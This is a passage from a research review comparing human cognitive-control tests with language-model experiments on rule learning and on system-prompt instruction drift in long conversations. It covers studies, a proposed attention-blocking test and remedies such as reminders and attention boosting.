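In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which to use. They learn the rule by being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule occasionally changes without warning. Two papers from 2025 tested language models on versions of this task and reached opposite conclusions.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 102 cards described in text. The models sorted 27 to 44 percent of them correctly, while people typically manage 70 to 80 percent. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33 percent. The models did no better after more cards under the same rule, and all of them got worse as the conversation went on.

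In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) tested three commercial models on 64 cards. The rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The table shows the average number of runs of ten each model completed. Thirty healthy adults averaged 4.7.

| Model | Direct answer, images | Direct answer, text | Step by step, images | Step by step, text |
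|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The two sets of results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Models that answered directly did badly in both. De Langis and colleagues never let their models reason step by step, because the human tests require quick answers that leave little time to deliberate.

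Written reasoning could help a model work out the new rule, and it could also leave the rule in the text for the next card. Hao and colleagues didn't separate these effects. They counted how often a model made an error after five to nine correct answers in a row, which suggests that it had found the rule and then lost it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no such errors when it reasoned step by step about text. GPT-4o made about one per test when it reasoned about images, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to a rule.

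Card sorting is also less like following a system prompt than the other tests are. The model has to discover the rule and give it up when it changes, whereas an instruction like "Always reply in French" is stated at the start and never changes.

### The AX-CPT and a cue that never disappears

The AX-CPT is the most direct test of the two modes in people, but there is very little evidence on how language models perform on it. One small source is *I'm sharing a small public release around two AX-CPT-style LLM experiments*, posted by the user neuro-bot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In some summaries, the size of the context window (how much text the model can use at once) seemed to matter more than the experiments' "monitoring" condition. Accuracy also seemed to depend on the type of the previous trial.

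Both results would make sense if earlier trials influenced later answers, as they did with Gemma on the n-back task. However, neuro-bot calls the release minimal and exploratory, and the announcement gives no AY or BX error rates, so it is not evidence for either proactive or reactive control.

Even a larger and more careful version would not show when the model used the cue. When a person sees the X, the cue has been gone for several seconds, so they must have kept it in mind or must now recall it. When a language model reaches the X, the cue's keys and values are still in the cache, unchanged. A correct answer on a BX trial shows only that the cue made a difference. The memory decay and retrieval time in the account by Shvartsman and colleagues can't separate proactive from reactive control here either, because the stored cue doesn't decay and looking it up takes no extra time.

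In Lieder and Iwama's formulas, AY and BX error rates are both proportional to $1-r$, where $r$ is the chance of recalling the rule at the probe. If a model looks up the cue correctly 99 percent of the time and prepares on 80 percent of trials, it will make errors on 0.7 percent of AY trials and 0.2 percent of BX trials. If it always looks up the cue correctly, it will make no errors of either kind, however often it prepares.

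### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It involves reading the exact probability of each answer and stopping chosen tokens from attending to other tokens, both of which researchers can do with an open model but not with a person.

The prompt tells the model to answer "yes" when an X follows an A and "no" otherwise. It then gives a series of completed trials in which an X follows seven out of eight As, so there is a reason to prepare. The test trial consists of the cue, 200 tokens of unrelated text (the filler), the probe and the word "Answer:", in that order. The researcher first checks that the model gets all four trial types right without the filler. Otherwise, a later failure might only mean that the model had misunderstood the task.

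For the first measurement, the researcher stops the text at the end of the filler, before the probe, adds "Answer:" and compares the probability of "yes" after an A and after a B. This comparison isn't enough, because the model could retrieve the cue and predict an X only when it reaches "Answer:". The researcher also blocks attention from "Answer:" to the cue at every layer. The filler tokens can still attend to the cue, so if "yes" remains more probable after an A, the filler must be carrying information about the cue (relay).

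Next, the researcher looks for an AY cost. After an A, a model that has prepared to say "yes" should be less sure of "no" when the probe turns out to be a T. Since the model may almost always answer correctly, it is better to compare log-odds than errors:

$$\text{AY cost}=\log\frac{P(\text{no}\mid BY)}{P(\text{yes}\mid BY)}-\log\frac{P(\text{no}\mid AY)}{P(\text{yes}\mid AY)}$$

A model could also show this drop in performance by attending to the cue A only after the probe T appears, so the researcher blocks attention from both the probe and "Answer:" to the cue and measures the drop again.

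| Invented data | P(no) on BY trials | P(no) on AY trials | AY cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, cue readable | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Proactive model, cue blocked | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| Reactive model, cue blocked | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

The two models look the same when they can read the cue. When the cue is blocked, the proactive model keeps two thirds of its AY deficit (how much worse it does on AY trials than on BY trials) because it prepared during the filler. The reactive model's deficit disappears because it can no longer tell the two trial types apart.

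The same block shows whether the model still follows the rule on BX trials. A model that relied on looking up the cue will now treat AX and BX trials alike. Since most Xs in the examples called for "yes", it will probably answer "yes" to both, which is wrong on BX trials. A model that carried the cue forward can still answer "no" on BX trials.

The attention block has to cover the punctuation after the cue as well, because models can store a summary of an instruction at its final full stop. The researcher should also block filler text of the same length in a separate run, to check whether blocking attention disrupts the model regardless of which text is blocked.

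If the model still follows the rule, the filler carries enough information for a correct answer, but the model may normally look up the cue anyway. To test this, the researcher can leave the cue readable and replace the filler's keys and values with those from a trial with the opposite cue. The answer should then follow whichever source the model normally relies on more.

| Measurement | Proactive control predicts | Reactive control predicts |
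|---|---|---|
| "Yes" before the probe, cue blocked | More probable after A than after B | Equally probable after both |
| AY cost, cue readable | Present | Present or absent |
| AY cost, cue blocked | Mostly remains | Disappears |
| BX trials, cue blocked | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |
| Cue readable, filler from the opposite cue | Answer tends to follow the filler | Answer follows the cue |

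The results might not fit either the proactive or the reactive pattern. A model could attend to the cue throughout the filler but still need to attend to it again to answer, so it would fail on BX trials with the cue blocked even though it had kept the cue active. To detect this, the researcher could check whether the hidden states during the filler differ between A and B trials. Repeating the test with filler of 20, 2,000 and 20,000 tokens would show whether a model that prepares over short distances still does so over long ones.

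In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) used a related method to test whether a model's choice depends on one decisive piece of its context. Removing that piece reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 99.8 to 3.7 percent. In another experiment, Jia replaced it with the corresponding piece from a different case. The newer gpt-5.4-mini followed the replacement 96 percent of the time, and qwen3-max followed it 53 percent.

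These effects are large, so this kind of intervention can work well. But Jia changed the prompt itself, which also changes anything that later tokens could have carried forward. The result therefore shows that the models used the information, but not when they used it. Blocking attention only from the probe onwards leaves the earlier processing intact, so it can distinguish proactive from reactive control.

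### Do these tests measure the same thing in models?

A test designed for people may measure something else in a language model. De Langis and colleagues gave models the flanker task, which requires responding to the middle letter of a string such as "BBCBB" and ignoring the rest. Models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but only 40 to 60 percent correct when the surrounding letters called for the other one. The models may have failed to ignore the surrounding letters, but de Langis and colleagues point out that the models may instead have trouble with the idea of the centre. Models read tokens, not letters, so the middle letter may not be a separate item in their input.

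A model can also fail by refusing to take part. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly people associate groups with qualities. They warn that researchers often confuse refusals with poor performance, and analyse the two separately.

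Conversely, a test can be hard for people because of a limit that models don't have. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but de Langis and colleagues found that even small models could repeat 50 almost perfectly. Much of the AX-CPT's difficulty for people comes from having to remember a letter for a few seconds, which isn't difficult for a model.

These are good reasons not to interpret a model's score as if it were a person's. A low Stroop score doesn't show that a model has weak inhibition in the human sense, and a high AX-CPT score wouldn't show that it maintains goals. Even in people, scores on one of these tasks hardly predict scores on another.

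Researchers can, however, rule out some alternative explanations. Hu and Lewis checked whether wrong answers would have been right under a different rule, to distinguish models that had misunderstood the task from those that had drifted from it. Hao and colleagues repeated their test with planets and moons instead of cards, in case the models had memorised the original, and got similar results. De Langis and colleagues used 30 versions of each prompt and recorded both the model's answer and the probability it gave to the right one. On the flanker task, this probability was lower when the letters conflicted, even when the model answered correctly, so interference could be detected without errors.

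The objection is also weaker against an experiment that changes one thing at a time. The planted errors made Gemma follow its instructions less, whether or not the n-back task measures working memory in a language model. The proposed test doesn't assume that a model has anything like human memory or a prefrontal cortex. It would measure when the cue affects processing and whether the answer depends on looking at the cue again, which mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

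## What each mode predicts about instruction drift, and what has been measured

Blocking attention to an instruction would show fairly directly whether a model had carried it forward. Studies of instruction drift give less direct evidence, but they use whole conversations, some thousands of tokens long. If the travel assistant replies in French for ten turns and then slips into English, the cause of the slip and the remedy should depend on whether the model was carrying the instruction forward or recovering it.

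### The predictions

If the model recovers an instruction only when something in the text brings it up, a triggered instruction should outlast a standing one, because its trigger arrives with the customer's message however long the conversation has been. Text that favours a different response should also reduce adherence more than the same amount of neutral text. A reminder just before the reply should restore adherence, though perhaps not for long.

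If the model maintains the instruction, triggered and standing instructions should last about equally well. Distracting text should do little harm, and a reminder should help little, because the model is already acting on the instruction.

| | Reactive control predicts | Proactive control predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered and standing instructions | Triggered ones last longer | Both last about equally well |
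| Text that goes against the instruction | More harm than neutral text of the same length | Little harm |
| A reminder just before the reply | A clear benefit, which fades | Little benefit |
| Extra attention to the instruction at every token | A clear benefit | Little benefit |

The right-hand column assumes that maintenance works. If it fails, the two modes are hard to tell apart. A goal the model carries from token to token might weaken as text accumulates, so that adherence falls with length and a reminder restores it. We would expect the same if the instruction had instead become harder to find. Both modes also predict that earlier French replies will help and that a model told to be polite will stay polite, since both could happen without the instruction.

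If a reminder helps, that is therefore evidence against successful maintenance, but not against maintenance that has broken down. How long the benefit lasts is more informative. It should last for several replies if the model can maintain a goal once reminded of it; otherwise, adherence should fall again until the next reminder.

### Self-chats from 2024

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured drift by having a chatbot talk to a copy of itself. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one might have to reply in French while the other had to sound very happy. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and used a program to score how well the new answer followed the system prompt.

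Across 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its own prompt and gradually began to follow the other copy's. It had never seen that prompt, so it could only have picked it up from the other copy's messages. This looks like interference from recent text. But the chatbot also drifted when the other copy had no system prompt, so a partner with a conflicting style can't be the whole explanation. Neither set-up required the partner to ask for a change.

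Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing attention. They tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations and added up the attention weights on the prompt's tokens. The total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

Dilution alone would produce a different pattern. If a 200-token prompt were followed by user messages of 100 tokens and replies of 300 tokens, and every token received equal attention, the prompt's share of attention would be 67 percent at the start of the first reply, 33 percent at the end of it and 29 percent at the start of the second. Most of the fall would occur during the reply, where Li and colleagues saw hardly any.

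Their explanation is that the hidden states of the model's own tokens point in much the same directions as those of the prompt, while a user's tokens add new directions. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer. A new message may also contain something the model needs to attend to, while its own last sentence usually doesn't. On either explanation, how much attention the prompt loses depends on the kind of text added as well as the amount, which favours the reactive prediction about competition.

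However, this result is for one head in one small model. Li and colleagues also recorded the head's attention only while the model was replying, so the share may have fallen smoothly over the user's message instead of dropping at the boundary. They acknowledge that the result shows only that attention and adherence fall together.

In a single continuous text, the decline looks more like dilution. Xiang measured attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B as it processed human-written passages. Up to 2,048 tokens, average attention followed the dilution curve to within about 30 percent. Those passages had no change of speaker, so the two findings are compatible, although they come from different models and layers.

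### Length or competing text?

Longer conversations contain more text and more opportunities for competition. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated these two factors using 28 instructions, such as "Respond in three sentences" and "Never use the letter 'y' in a response". They put an instruction at the start of a conversation, padded the conversation to 10, 25 or 50 turns with trivia questions or everyday dialogue, and checked whether the model's last reply followed the instruction.

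The padding included replies presented as the model's own. Robinette and colleagues left these replies unaltered in some conversations, edited them all to follow the instruction in others, and edited them all to break it in the rest. The three versions were similar in length, averaging 4,693, 4,745 and 4,865 tokens with 50 turns of trivia.

Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B all followed the instruction most often when the earlier replies had followed it, and much less often when the earlier replies had broken it. This effect was larger in longer conversations. About 4,800 tokens of conversation can therefore support or undermine an instruction, depending on what they contain.

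A model that maintained its instruction well should have been more resistant than this. But reactive control isn't the only possible explanation. Forty-nine replies that ignore a rule, with no complaint from the user, are some evidence that the rule doesn't matter, and a person holding the rule in mind might also give it up. The model may also have just continued the pattern of the earlier replies.

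Length seems to matter as well. Gemma 2 27B did better after unaltered everyday dialogue than after trivia in which every reply followed the instruction. Robinette and colleagues think this is because the dialogues were shorter, at about 2,800 tokens for 50 turns. The dialogues and trivia also differed in subject matter, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between edited replies.

The last question in each conversation could also cause interference. Half of these questions were meant to be difficult, such as asking for the colour of grass after forbidding the word "green". The habitual answer breaks the rule, as in an incongruent Stroop item, even though the user hasn't withdrawn the rule or asked the model to break it. The other half included questions like "What is gene therapy?", which a model could answer without saying "green" even if the instruction had no effect.

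### Does drift level off?

If adherence keeps falling, any long conversation will eventually defeat the instruction. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a level that depends on the model. They compared the probabilities that a test model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference:

$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

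Here $q_t(y)$ is the test model's probability for token $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's. The divergence $D_t$ is zero when the two distributions are the same.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in three bullet points and a formal tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. This is a poor test of drift in the strict sense, because the user was pressing for a change. In the other task, from a benchmark called τ-bench, the model played a customer talking to a shop or airline assistant. The customer had a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and nobody asked it to change that goal.

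In the τ-bench conversations, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band and sometimes fell slightly, even without reminders. For the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues also estimated where each model would settle by fitting a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t+\text{noise},\qquad D^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means that high divergence tends to fall, and $D^*$ is the level at which no further change is expected. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, $b$ was −1.049 and $D^*$ was 14.8. The paper interprets the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal.

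But pure noise would give nearly the same result. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, independently at each turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The slope would be −1 and the line would explain half of the variation. For Llama 3.1 70B, it explained 49 percent. The data are good evidence that divergence did not build up over eight turns, but they do little to support a restoring force.

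Both modes could produce turns in which how well the model follows an instruction is unrelated to how well it followed it on the turn before. Under reactive control, the model would retrieve its goal afresh each turn, so a poor turn would leave the stored instruction intact. Under proactive control, the model would hold the goal steadily, and the differences between turns would come from noise in the measure.

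Dongre and colleagues reminded the models of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, which lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in the three models they tested. Ratings by another language model rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The averages cover every turn, including those before the first reminder, so the effect at the reminders themselves was probably larger. Divergence sometimes rose again afterwards.

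The paper describes the reduction as consistent, but one of its estimates is an increase. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered $D^*$ from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 in the 70B model. The fits are so noisy that neither change means much.

### Reminders when nobody presses for a change

In the most useful recent study of reminders, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the conversation partner never tries to change the model's behaviour. Models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend, who listened and asked short, open questions. A standing instruction set the student's persona, and nothing in the conversation restated it.

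The study included 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, the newest models in any of these drift experiments. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest two replies on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a total score from 0 to 54. They saw only those four turns, without the instructions.

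The first kind of reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, and the second repeated the whole persona. For the third, a separate model compared the student's latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote a correction of two to four sentences, for example telling the student to seem more restless. In some conversations, reminders came on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In others, a reminder came only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its starting value.

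| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona" | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona" | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

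(The last column covers the period from the second rating onwards, when reminders could first have an effect. The scores average over the four models.)

Without reminders, the score fell by almost three quarters, although the friend did nothing to discourage the behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with successful maintenance, but some of the fall may have another cause. A student who has already described losing a notebook and missing a deadline may have fewer symptoms left to mention, and raters who see only the latest four turns would then give a lower score even if the model was still maintaining the persona.

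The short reminder is the closest thing here to a pure retrieval cue. It contains nothing about ADHD, so any benefit must come from the model making more use of the original system prompt. The benefit suggests that the persona was still available but had lost some of its influence, like a goal that a person remembers when reminded of it. The benefit was clear for a student with severe symptoms but not statistically reliable for one with moderate symptoms. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better overall.

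With the fixed schedule, the score fell and recovered in a way that looks reactive. When no reminder came between two ratings, the score dropped by an average of 4.8 points with the short reminder and 5.2 with the whole persona. When a reminder did come between them, it fell by 0.5 points with the short reminder and rose by 0.8 with the whole persona. The intervals without reminders include the steep decline at the start of each conversation, which exaggerates the contrast. If that first drop was about 8 points, as it seems to have been without reminders, the later ones were still about 3 or 4 points each.

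The benefit was short-lived partly because of the experiment's design. Leins and colleagues left each reminder in the context for just one reply, then removed it. From then on, the model processed the conversation without the reminder, so only the wording of that one reply could carry the effect forward. Even a model that was good at maintaining a goal could not have retained whatever the reminder had activated. A better test would leave the reminder in place and measure whether adherence still fell over the next several replies.

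The same detail makes the modest benefits less surprising. On the fixed schedule, only 3 of the student's 14 replies had a reminder in the context. In a separate set of conversations with five reminders, the score fell a little less. (The last rating came just after a scheduled reminder, so the last scores in the table also flatter the fixed schedule slightly.)

Reminders sent only after drift occurred worked no better overall than reminders sent on a fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that a correction triggered by drift can only come after some drift has happened. This is the same trade-off between early selection and late correction, but it applies to the software that sends the reminders and is not evidence about how the model itself works.

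The specific corrections had by far the largest effect. Leins and colleagues suggest that the model may still have had the description but failed to turn it into behaviour that suited the moment. A correction such as "interrupt your friend" states that behaviour directly. But the corrections were based on the same questionnaire that measured the outcome, so they may have taught the model to score well on it. The condition also added recent ratings and a second model, and Leins and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

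### Do triggers protect an instruction?

Comparing triggered with standing instructions separates the modes better than most comparisons, but no experiment described so far does this directly. The set from Robinette and colleagues has one type of triggered instruction, which is to reply "ACCESS GRANTED" if the user asks a certain question, such as who stole the cookie from the cookie jar. Its two sample test questions are requests for a story about a magical creature and for the best way to store cookies. Neither contains the trigger, so a model that had lost the instruction completely would pass both.

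Work on personas offers some indirect evidence. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies by their own group in which models gave stable answers when asked directly about their persona, while their spontaneous expression of it faded over the conversation. A direct question strongly cues the relevant part of the prompt, so the same instruction seems to last longer when something cues it, as reactive control predicts. However, describing a trait is easier than acting it out throughout a long conversation, so even a model that held the persona description steadily might describe the trait better than it acted it out.

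Triggers might also explain why divergence stayed level in τ-bench while the ADHD scores kept falling. A shop assistant who asks which item the customer wants to exchange brings up the customer's goal, but a friend who asks what happened next in class does much less to bring up restlessness. Leins and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. The two studies also used different models and measured different things.

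A direct test would give the same model "Always end with the number of the complaints desk" in some conversations and "If the customer mentions a refund, end with the number of the complaints desk" in others. After 5, 20 or 80 turns of neutral conversation, the customer would mention a refund, so both instructions would require the reply to end with the number. The earlier replies in both conditions would have to either all include the number or all leave it out. Otherwise, the model's past replies under the standing instruction would serve as examples of what to do. If the model still followed the triggered instruction after more turns than the standing one, that would favour reactive control.

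### Constant pressure instead of a cue

A reminder supplies a cue, which the model must still respond to. Other remedies change the model's computation at every token, whether or not the instruction is relevant at that point, so they are more like an artificial form of proactive control.

The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, split-softmax, increases the system prompt's share of attention. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $\pi$ is the total weight on the prompt, the new weights are

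$$\alpha_i'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[8pt]\dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$k$ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values give a stronger boost. With $k=0.5$, the prompt's share of attention rises from 10 percent to 32 percent, and the weight on each token outside the prompt falls by about a quarter. A share of 50 percent rises to 71 percent, so the boost is proportionally largest where the prompt has lost the most attention.

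Li and colleagues compared this with repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages. They also tried classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. To measure any loss of general ability, they asked the chatbot questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, partway through the conversation. All three methods lowered its score when they were strong enough to improve adherence substantially.

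For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the prompt, without using space in the context. Split-softmax did better early in the conversation, but repetition did better later, perhaps because by then the context contained several copies of the prompt, some of them recent. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round, but its benefit didn't last. These comparisons used only one chatbot and five system prompts.

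Xiang tried a boost designed to cancel dilution. It adds $s\log(n/P)$ to the attention score of each prompt token, where $n$ is the number of tokens so far, $P$ is the length of the prompt and $s$ is the strength. If attention were otherwise equal, a 200-token prompt would get 1 percent of the attention after 20,000 tokens without the boost, 9 percent with $s=0.5$ and 50 percent with $s=1$.

The table shows how this affected trained Pythia-160m. As before, a lower exponent, measured here in the last layer, means that the difference between two prompts fades more slowly. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt.

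| Strength | Exponent, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | Exponent, other text boosted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed forgetting much more than boosting the other text, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. A version fitted separately to each attention head stopped the fading altogether, but it raised perplexity by at least 140 percent.

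Xiang then tested an actual instruction, to answer only in French, on small instruction-tuned models. Over 2,048 tokens of a single reply, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct stayed entirely in French in 31 percent of samples without a boost and 94 percent with $s=0.5$. The larger 1.5B model went from 84 percent to between 94 and 100 percent.

The gain was less certain in conversations where an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter of a story. The user's English provided interference, but the user never asked for replies in English. Without a boost, 78 percent of the 1.5B model's conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 84 percent with a boost of 0.1 and 91 percent with a boost of 0.25. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the largest difference is about four conversations, and Xiang treats it as a trend.

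A constant boost of the same average strength did about as well as one that grew with the conversation. The model seems to have needed more attention to the instruction, but the increase did not have to match the dilution exactly. The benefit also doesn't show which mode the model normally uses, because the boost acts on every token after the prompt, including those in the user's messages. It could help the model reread the instruction when it replies, or help earlier tokens pass the instruction on.

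### What the pressure costs

As a side effect, the model talked about the instruction more often. Among single long replies from the 1.5B model, the share that mentioned it in the second half rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Xiang had forced these replies to a fixed length, and much of the text was filler after the story had ended. In the conversations about chapters, where the model could stop naturally, the extra mentions were mostly in the first reply, and replies were about 10 percent shorter.

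These drawbacks resemble some of those of proactive control in people, who do worse when they have prepared for the wrong event. Perplexity rose on passages unrelated to the prompt, where extra attention to it didn't help. In a preliminary test at full strength, perplexity rose by 14.0 percent on human-written text and 8.3 percent on text the model had written in response to the prompt. Talking about the instruction when nobody has asked is a little like pressing the button on a no-go trial after training in preparation, since in both cases something meant to help produces an inappropriate response.

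The resemblance is limited because people tend to prepare when it seems worth the effort, whereas the boost is applied from outside, regardless of what the model is doing. Its drawbacks may therefore come more from the crudeness of the intervention than from holding a goal in general. A model that had learned to give its instructions the right amount of weight might avoid most of them.

Activation steering also acts continuously, but it adds a vector to the hidden states instead of changing the attention weights. Li and colleagues mention the function vectors found by Todd and colleagues as a way to keep a prompt's effect without repeating its text. Because the vector would supply the goal at every token, the method could work even after the instruction had dropped out of the context, when boosting attention could not help. None of the drift experiments covered here tried it. Davidson and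 colleagues' instruction vectors restored only part of the accuracy on simple tasks, which suggests that a vector may lose some of what a written instruction contains.

Steering seems best suited to standing instructions about style or language, which apply to every reply. For a triggered instruction, something would have to switch the vector on when the trigger appeared, which would itself be reactive control. If the vector stayed on, the travel assistant might give the complaints desk's number to a customer who had asked about breakfast.
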